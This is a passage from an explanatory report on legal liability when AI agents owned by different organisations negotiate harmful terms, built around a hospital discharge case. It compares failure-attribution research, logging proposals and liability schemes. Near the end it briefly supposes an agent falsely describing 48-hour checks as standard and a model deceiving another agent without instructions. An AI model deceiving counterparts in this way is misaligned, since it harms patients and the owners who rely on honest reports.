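Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may also update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation. They call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable and dated link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. An expert would then know which model to test, but somebody also has to keep a working copy. The hospital could require its supplier to keep one for as long as patients can sue.

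A replay needs both agents, and the company may refuse to provide its own. The hospital's expert would then have to build an imitation of that agent from its messages alone. The imitation might accept daily checks in 80% of runs, but that figure would depend heavily on the expert's guesses about the company's mandate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend reporting such findings with low confidence.

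English courts can be generous to a claimant when the defendant is to blame for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, so the Court of Appeal took a favourable view of a seaman's evidence that his work had damaged his hearing. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce thinks a court might do the same if a developer should have ensured that a system recorded its inputs but did not. This gives organisations a good reason to keep logs, but it helps a claimant only if the failure to keep them was a breach of duty.

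### Can software identify the agent at fault?

Researchers have tried to find the cause of a failure from the log alone, which would take much less work than a replay. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question. For each failure, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, and marked the agent and step responsible. The labeling took them more than 80 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

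Language models did much worse. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Accuracy has since improved. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) presents a method that examines the points where one agent uses information from another and checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. Over five sets of failures, it had the highest average accuracy of eight methods running on the same model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports outperforming the other methods it tested at finding the step that caused the failure in both parts of Who&When.

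| | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results of 2025 on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| BLADE, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| BLADE, natural failures of the Magentic-One system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE, failures of Magentic-One from planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The last two rows show how much the average depends on the type of failure. The planted errors come from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the labels more reliable, but a court would face natural failures, for which BLADE named the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. That accuracy is useful for choosing which messages to replay first, but far too weak to prove fault.

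These methods also assume that the agents share a task with a right answer. The hospital's and company's agents had opposing goals, and neither made a mistake under its mandate. If an investigator treats both concessions as errors, the Who&When definition picks the earliest one, when the hospital agent accepted less frequent checks. Shah's basic rule picks the last step at which a different decision would still have changed the outcome, when the company agent accepted early discharge. The two rules assign blame to different organisations because of the order in which their agents conceded, which has nothing to do with who was careless.

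Shah's tool has another method, based on the Shapley value, for failures that happen only when two steps combine. In an artificial test with a known answer, it gave the two steps almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. This method suits the hospital case better, though Shah has validated the tool only on artificial examples.

### Proposals for better records

In June 2026, Srinivasan called for a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A verifiable identity standard would link each agent to its developer. Srinivasan designed this for chains of delegation, and a record of a negotiation must also include the agent's owner and the version of its mandate. Without them, the patient could trace the discharge agent to a software supplier but not learn what the hospital had told it to accept.

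Some of the technology exists. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that has published common conventions for tracing agents' actions, and to work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop standards and guidance on how agents work together, identify themselves and stay secure (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes plans for listening sessions with the health care, finance and education sectors. In November, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reported that a separate NIST concept paper on agent identity had drawn more than 600 formal responses.

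Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

None of this is binding. Srinivasan's proposal is a blog post, Singapore's framework is voluntary, and NIST's standards become compulsory only if a law or contract adopts them. The EU AI Act's logging duty will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but Mahale finds that it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Two organisations could therefore comply fully with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct what their agents did.

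For now, the two owners can create a binding duty most directly by signing a contract. The hospital and the company could agree to exchange signed messages and receipts, keep dated mandates and working copies of their agents, and give a neutral expert access to both after an injury. The patient could not normally enforce that contract, but could ask a court to order disclosure of the records kept under it.

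## Which proposed ways of allocating responsibility hold up?

Under existing law, the heart patient can probably recover damages from the two organisations if both were careless, but may get nothing if both took care and neither agent was defective. Lawyers, legislators and AI researchers have proposed other ways to allocate responsibility, which fall into seven groups. Most of these proposals were designed for a single AI system or a chain of delegation, so they need adapting for two owners whose agents negotiate.

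### Five tests

A scheme for negotiated outcomes should do well on five questions:

- Does the injured party receive full compensation even if one owner is insolvent?
- Does each owner have a reason to care about the combined terms?
- Can a court apply the scheme using records that exist?
- Does the scheme cover losses other than physical injury?
- Does useful negotiation remain affordable?

These aims conflict. Making every owner liable for everything would protect the patient, but a shop selling $20 items might then stop using agents.

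Yao's method relies on the log of one person working with one agent, but in a negotiation the two owners' logs may differ. A scheme that depends on identifying exactly which agent caused what will often fail for lack of evidence.

English negligence law readily compensates physical injury but allows claims for purely financial loss only in limited situations, so a scheme based on negligence has the same limit. However, one side's loss in a negotiation is often the other's gain, and nobody should be compensated just for agreeing to a poor price. The losses that matter here come from wrongs such as deception, discrimination or leaked data.

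### Each owner answers only for its own agent

The simplest scheme makes each owner pay only for its own agent's part in the harm. This ties liability to what each owner controlled, because the hospital set its own agent's limits and could not see those of the monitoring company's agent. It also lets an owner estimate what it might owe without investigating everyone its agent deals with.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes a similar approach to discrimination claims over decisions that automated systems materially influence. From January 2027, courts must divide responsibility between a system's developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The statute creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for.

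Dividing fault is harder when the harm comes from a combination of terms. In the hospital case, early discharge alone adds 1 percentage point of risk and infrequent checks alone add 3, but together they add 8. If each owner paid only for the risk its agent's term would have added alone, the hospital would pay €50,000, the company would pay €150,000, and nobody would be responsible for the other €200,000. A court can avoid this by dividing the whole loss between the owners, for example equally, because each left out the same rule. But if the company is insolvent, the patient still receives only €200,000.

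Separate shares also weaken the incentive to make the combination safe. Suppose the two agents settle 100 plans like this one a year, and a joint testing programme costing €1.5 million would reduce the risk of injury from 9% to 4%. The programme would prevent five injuries a year, avoiding €2 million in losses. If the owners split every loss equally, each would save only €1 million, so neither would pay for the programme unless the other agreed to share the cost.

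*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, contains a stronger version of the idea that owners answer for their agents. It proposes that anyone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the human. Courts would judge the system by the standard they apply to people until machines outperform people, and then by comparison with similar technology that the owner could be expected to use.

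This would close the gap that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left when it concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Neither organisation could escape liability by showing that its managers had been careful, because a competent nurse would have refused the plan. The patient would still lose if a competent nurse would have accepted the plan, which might happen if nobody had yet studied the two terms together.

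### Every liable owner owes the whole loss

Joint and several liability solves the insolvency problem as long as one liable owner can pay. It would also give the hospital a reason to fund the testing programme alone if the company could pay nothing, because the hospital would then save the full €2 million. When both owners can pay, they bear the same shares as before and still have to agree to split the cost.

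*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for the United States, where many states have limited joint and several liability. The rule would apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm.

They base the proposal partly on an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases and divided the blame between the victim, the company deploying an AI system, the system's user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. One participant, who had put 15% on the AI, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

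In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. This includes people who only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, and a stricter measure that adjusts for such scaling gives 27%. Joint and several liability would protect victims when blame moves to a user with little money, but not when it moves to the victims themselves, because their own share reduces their compensation.

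The experiment is weak evidence about cases like the heart patient's. Nguyen and colleagues wrote two of the four cases so that the deployer was not at fault, and moving the AI's share to someone else was reasonable there. None of the cases involved agents with different owners. In addition, a judge would normally decide the heart patient's claim without a jury.

The experiment is more useful for testing whether jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich defendant pay. Telling participants about joint and several liability increased findings of fault against the deployer by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible.

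The main objection is that a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay for everything. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could burden small companies and slow innovation, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it. Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of fault passes a threshold, such as 51%. That would not protect the heart patient if two owners who left the same rule out of their mandates were each 50% at fault. Neither would reach the threshold, so the patient would again depend on both being able to pay.

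### The rule for "commercial and technological units"

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a special form of joint and several liability for products and services that work together. Suppose a smart alarm fails to alert the police to a burglary. Different companies made the alarm, the smart home equipment and the software platform connecting them. The owner can show that something in this combination failed, but not which part.

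Under the proposal, the companies would all be liable if they cooperated, by contract or a similar arrangement, to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit". A court would consider whether they coordinated their marketing, how far their products depended on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination was. The homeowner's internet provider would normally fall outside the unit, because the alarm works with any provider.

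The experts' reasoning applies well to agents that interact. Without such a rule, a company could make itself harder to sue by splitting one product into parts from several suppliers. The suppliers are also better placed than the victim to control risks that arise between the parts and to agree in advance who will pay for accidents.

The hospital and the monitoring company might well count as a unit if they offered patients a joint home-recovery service and the hospital used no other monitoring company. If their agents had met through an open protocol and could have dealt with dozens of other agents, the company would look more like the internet provider. The agents' technical connection would be the same in both cases, so whether the two companies count as a unit would depend mostly on their business relationship.

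Even if they are a unit, the rule doesn't solve the patient's problem. It helps a victim who can prove that at least one part of the unit caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but cannot tell which part. For example, it would help if either the hospital's agent had misread the medical record or the company's agent had lied about its nurses' availability, and nobody could establish which. In the patient's case, everyone knows what each agent conceded. The dispute is whether either concession creates liability, and if neither does, the unit owes nothing.

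### The maker of the coordinating agent is presumed responsible

When one agent divides a task among several others, an injured person may not know how many companies were involved. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, unless that developer rebuts the presumption. The proposal's other two options are joint and several liability and liability divided according to fault.

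The presumption gives the victim an obvious defendant. It also gives the developer a reason to control which other agents its agents can use, and to record what those other agents do. If the hospital's agent had hired one agent to plan transport and another to book a nurse, it would make sense to sue its developer first, because the developer designed the process that chose the other two.

But two opposing negotiators have no coordinator. The hospital's agent made the first proposal, and the company's agent made the last concession. A rule that blamed the maker of the agent that opened the talks would encourage makers to have their agents wait for the other side to start. Blaming the agent that made the last concession would encourage agents to hold out, even when conceding would be safer for the patient.

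The presumption also concerns the maker, while the main mistakes in the hospital case were in the owners' mandates. The hospital's supplier could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its software allowed linked limits and that the hospital had not used them. The patient would then have to sue the hospital anyway, after spending time and money on a claim against the supplier.

Legislators could adapt the idea by choosing the responsible party before the agents negotiate. For discharge plans this could be the hospital, for the same reasons that make it the natural choice as a named integrator. This version needs no record of which agent led the negotiation. But choosing a party in advance would be much harder when two companies of equal standing trade with each other.

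### The platform owes a duty of care

Some agents negotiate on a platform that a third company runs. The operator may be the only party that can read both sides of every negotiation, and it can compare outcomes across thousands of owners.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, mainly propose a way for courts to trace an AI system's harmful behaviour back to human choices. Courts would examine the system's goals in place of intention, its ability to predict consequences in place of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of reasonable care. They would then map how developers, owners and users shaped each one. For example, most of the responsibility would fall on a user who deliberately defeated sound safeguards, but on the developer if it knew the safeguards would fail in ordinary use.

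This method would correctly direct attention to the safeguard missing from each of the two mandates in the hospital case. But Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that some emergent behaviour may be hard to trace to particular design choices. They briefly consider platforms where an agent absorbs strategies from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace its conduct to one owner. They suggest that a platform's decision to allow unrestricted, unmoderated interaction is a choice about safety. A court could then hold the operator to the same duty of care as a developer who leaves out a content filter. They add that the free-speech reasons for protecting platforms from liability are weaker when the speakers are AI agents.

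In the simulated marketplace described earlier, search settings affected how much customers lost, which supports part of this argument. If a discharge marketplace had hosted the hospital negotiation, its operator could have blocked the combination of day-3 discharge and 48-hour checks for heart patients, or noticed after several injuries that it was dangerous.

The two agents in the hospital case contacted each other directly, so there is no platform to sue. The scheme's main weakness is that owners can bypass platforms in this way. If hosting negotiations creates liability, platforms will charge for the risk, and owners can avoid the charge by connecting their agents directly. Some negotiations would then move to places where nobody can see both sides. A duty of care would do more good if owners who use a supervised platform also got a benefit, such as cheaper insurance.

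The scope of an operator's duty may also depend on the market. An operator can reasonably look for fake identities, hidden instructions and repeated complaints in any market. But spotting a dangerous pair of medical terms takes clinical knowledge, which a court could expect from a marketplace for patient discharge but not from one that mostly sells office furniture.

### The owners agree in advance

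Owners who deal with each other regularly can write a contract before their agents negotiate, which could divide losses between the owners, require insurance and forbid certain terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a technical version in which every agent is registered to an identified legal person and carries machine-readable legal terms. Software would check each action against those terms as the agent works.

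The best argument for this scheme is that it can prevent the injury. The hospital and the company could agree that no heart patient leaves on day 3 without daily checks, and have software reject any plan that breaks the rule. Writing the contract would also give clinicians from both sides a chance to discuss the terms, which they did not do in the hospital case.

A contract can also cover financial loss, leaked secrets and the cost of investigating an incident. The owners can use it to specify which records they will keep, so that a later dispute does not depend on what their suppliers happened to log.

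However, the contract cannot reduce what the owners owe the patient, who never agreed to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists remaining common-law liability and participants who stay outside the system among the limits of its design. If the contract makes the company responsible for every injury and the company is insolvent, the hospital still has to pay whatever it owes the patient under general law, and its contractual right to repayment may be worthless.

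A stronger party can also use a contract to avoid paying for its own carelessness. A large software supplier might require a small clinic to cover every claim against the supplier, which would leave the supplier with less reason to make its agent safe. The Colorado General Assembly voided such promises where they would shift damages for a developer's or deployer's own discrimination to the other party. Both can still claim on insurance. The legislature made an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties, if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not provided for.

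Agents that meet for the first time have no earlier contract. Their owners could publish standard terms in their agent cards for the agents to accept before bargaining. That would work for spending limits, confidentiality and which court hears a dispute. It would not have identified the dangerous pair of terms unless someone had already put a rule about that pair into the standard.

### Strict liability with insurance or a fund

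Strict liability would help the patient most if both organisations had taken reasonable care. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended it for some technologies and would apply it to the *operator*, meaning whoever controls the risk of the activity and benefits from it. A self-driving car may have two operators, an owner who decides where it goes and a company that continuously updates its software. The one with more control over the risk would be liable.

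The experts would not have applied strict liability to the two hospital agents. They recommended it mainly for machines that move through public spaces, such as cars, drones and heavy delivery robots. They thought it might be unsuitable even for a surgical robot, because the robot operates in a confined space and its patients have other legal protection, such as a contract with the hospital. The heart patient's case shows that this protection can be weak, since a hospital normally promises only careful treatment. Anyone who wants strict liability for discharge agents therefore needs a further argument, for example that the patient faces a serious physical risk and has no say in the negotiation.

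There would also be two operators, each controlling its own agent but not the combination. The experts' rule chooses between two operators of one system, so it would not determine which of these organisations should pay. Making both liable for the whole loss would solve this problem for the patient. The court would also not have to decide who had been careless, though the patient would still have to prove that the negotiated plan caused the injury.

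Insurance would protect the patient if the liable organisations ran out of money. The experts considered compulsory cover most suitable when harm is frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to have the money to compensate for it themselves. They cited motor insurance as a success. But insurers may refuse to cover a new risk if they cannot estimate it, and operators required to have insurance would then be unable to operate legally. Legislators could reduce this problem by capping liability or accepting other forms of financial security.

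Insurance can also weaken the incentive to avoid dangerous terms. Suppose an insurer pays €400,000 for every serious deterioration. The safest plan, with a 1% risk, costs the insurer an average of €4,000 per patient, and a plan with a 9% risk costs it €36,000. If one plan in 50 carries the 9% risk and the rest carry 1%, the insurer needs a flat premium of at least €4,640 per patient to cover its expected payouts. When the hospital's agent accepts one more 9% plan, the insurer's expected cost rises by €32,000, but the hospital pays nothing extra until its premium goes up. To preserve the hospital's incentive, the insurer would have to set the premium according to the combined terms or refuse to cover the dangerous pair.

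Mukherjee and Chang expect insurers to charge less for safer designs once they have better information. Insurers now struggle to price AI risks because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. If courts used clear criteria to judge an agent's goals and safeguards, insurers could audit the same features and set prices accordingly. This is plausible for hospital discharge, where an insurer could collect results from many hospitals, but less so for unusual negotiations that produce few claims.

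The experts gave compensation funds a limited role. A fund would pay where insurance was compulsory but the technology that caused the harm was uninsured or nobody could identify it, much as existing funds pay the victims of uninsured drivers. It would pay only people who already have a legal right to compensation, so it would not help the heart patient if no one was liable. The experts also suggested that people seriously injured by cybercrime could claim from a public scheme, as victims of violent crime do. In 2017, the European Parliament had raised the idea of a general fund for all smart autonomous robots.

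*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment from 2021, faulted the experts for saying too little about how compulsory insurance and no-fault funds would fit in. The criticism matters for negotiated outcomes because a no-fault fund could pay without a court deciding which agent or owner caused the harm. But such a fund needs contributors, and if every owner paid the same amount, careful hospitals would subsidise careless ones.

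Strict liability usually covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. Extending it to every bad deal would make bargaining pointless, because the owner whose agent got a good price might have to give the gain back. Requiring insurance would also be excessive for most purchases. In small sales like those in Anthropic's experiment, the few dollars at stake would barely cover the cost of the paperwork.

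### The agent itself pays

The law could treat the agents together as one legal person liable for the loss, instead of dividing the loss among several organisations. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. The paper suggests creating similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents. The patient could then bring one claim against the group that produced the plan.

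The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected legal personality for AI mainly because people and existing organisations can generally be held responsible for the harm it causes. The group also objected that a company has assets to pay claims with, but an AI agent has none unless someone supplies them. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, somebody would still have to buy its insurance or give it money. If that money fell short, victims would try to sue the people behind the car, and if it covered every claim, making the car a legal person would change very little.

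The two agents in the hospital case are also a poor match for a company. A company's employees work under one management, which can change how they cooperate, while these agents had separate owners and opposing goals. Treating the agents as a joint entity would require someone to decide when their messages created that entity and who had to fund it.

A deposit would provide the money without creating a new legal person. Each owner could pay into an account before its agent negotiates, and an injured party could claim from it. Suppose the hospital and the company together deposit €36,000 for each plan with a 9% chance of injury, to match the average cost of injuries per plan. After 100 such plans, the account holds €3.6 million, enough for nine injuries. But there is a 41% chance of ten or more, even if the 9% estimate is right and the injuries are independent. The owners would have to deposit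 considerably more, or buy insurance.

If the deposit were also the limit of their liability, the owners would have little reason to prevent losses above it. With €36,000 at stake for one patient, they could ignore the other €364,000 in losses from a serious injury. A deposit works better when everyone knows the largest possible loss in advance. If a shopping agent had a budget of $100, setting aside $100 would protect the seller if the buyer later refused to pay. The seller would not need to know who owned the agent.

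The 2021 assessment objected to the experts ruling out electronic personhood entirely. It may be useful for organising insurance or holding funds for a long-running group of agents. But the case for electronic personhood is much weaker if its main effect is to protect the owners' other assets from claims by people their agents have injured.

### How the schemes compare

The table applies only if a court has found liability under the rule in question. "Financial loss" means loss from a wrong such as deception, not from an unfavourable price alone.

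| Scheme | Full payment if one owner is insolvent | Reason to check the combined terms | Works with existing records | Covers financial loss | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner pays its own share | No | Limited | Often difficult to divide fault | Sometimes | Yes |
| Joint and several liability | Yes, if another liable owner can pay | Stronger, especially if the other owner is poor | Better, since the victim need not prove shares | Sometimes | Costly for small firms |
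| Presumption against the coordinating agent's maker | Yes, if the maker can pay | Mainly for the maker | Only where one agent clearly coordinates | Depends on the statute | Usually |
| Platform's duty of care | Yes, if a platform exists and can pay | Mainly for the platform | Yes, if the platform keeps messages | Sometimes | Depends on how much it must check |
| Contract between owners | No | Yes, if they discuss the terms | Yes, if they agree to keep records | Yes, between the owners | Yes |
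| Strict liability with insurance or a fund | Yes, up to any cap | Only if premiums depend on the terms | Mostly, but causation needs proof | Usually not | For serious risks only |
| Legal personality or a deposit | Only up to the money set aside | Only up to the money set aside | Yes, for a fixed sum such as a price | Yes | For small trades |

None of the schemes does well on everything. Joint and several liability is the best starting point for the patient's claim when someone is at fault, and a contract is the best way to make the owners consider the terms together. The two complement each other because joint and several liability covers what the owners owe the patient, while the contract covers what they owe each other.

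### Which schemes work together?

For hospital discharge, the hospital and the company could first agree on forbidden combinations, testing and records. If carelessness in the plan still injured a patient, each would be liable for the full €400,000, and their contract would set how they split it. Compulsory insurance would make that liability affordable for a small monitoring company and protect the hospital if the company became insolvent. This answers much of the concern about small firms, provided insurers offer cover.

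The Expert Group's proposal on logging would support this combination. Producers would have to equip technology to record its operation where that is proportionate. If a log was missing, or an organisation refused reasonable access to it, a court would presume that the missing information would have proved the victim's point, though the defendant could rebut this. An owner that had to pay because its agent could not keep logs could recover the money from the producer.

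For example, suppose the patient claims that the company's agent falsely described 48-hour checks as standard, and the company has deleted the agent's messages. The court would presume that the agent said this unless the company could show otherwise. The rule could not fill every gap in the evidence. It would be unfair to make the hospital prove what the company's agent said merely because the company deleted its own log.

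Treating an agent like a human helper would also fit here. The patient would not need to identify the manager who had left out a rule, and the owners would not have to pay when a competent nurse would have done the same as the agent. Legislators who also want to protect the patient in that last case would have to add strict liability or a no-fault fund.

Ordinary trade between businesses needs fewer safeguards. If two companies choose each other, can check each other's finances and risk only money, a contract with a spending limit and separate shares of liability may be enough. A deposit could cover small deals between agents whose owners do not know each other. Unlike the heart patient, these owners can refuse the terms or look for another trading partner.

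Some of the proposals conflict when combined. A deposit that caps liability would remove most of the protection that joint and several liability provides. A platform's duty of care is compatible with the owners' liability if it adds another defendant, but not if using a platform releases owners from their own duties.

### Where the disagreements remain

Colorado's legislators disagree with Nguyen and colleagues about who should bear the risk that a liable party cannot pay. Dividing liability by fault is fairer to a solvent owner that made a small mistake, while joint and several liability is fairer to a blameless victim. More evidence about AI agents will not settle this, since both sides could agree on everyone's share of the fault and still disagree about who should pay the insolvent party's share.

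The disagreement over strict liability depends more on facts. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if owners could not practically manage or insure the risk. Supporters of the motor-insurance model can reply that a duty to insure creates demand for the missing insurance. Mukherjee and Chang would start with clear legal standards and expect an insurance market to follow. Data on how often agents reach dangerous agreements would help decide between these positions, but the bargaining experiments have not yet produced it.

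There is also no agreement on how much model developers should pay. California's AB 316 stops them from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not set their share of liability. Colorado protects developers when deployers use their systems in ways the developers did not provide for, and the UK Taskforce thinks the maker of a general-purpose model will usually escape liability for uses it could not foresee. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

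In the hospital case, there is little reason to make the model's developer pay for a missing medical rule that both owners' clinicians knew. There would be more reason to do so if the model had deceived the other agent without instructions from its owner, because the developer could test for that behaviour and correct it for every customer, while an individual hospital might not discover it until after an injury.
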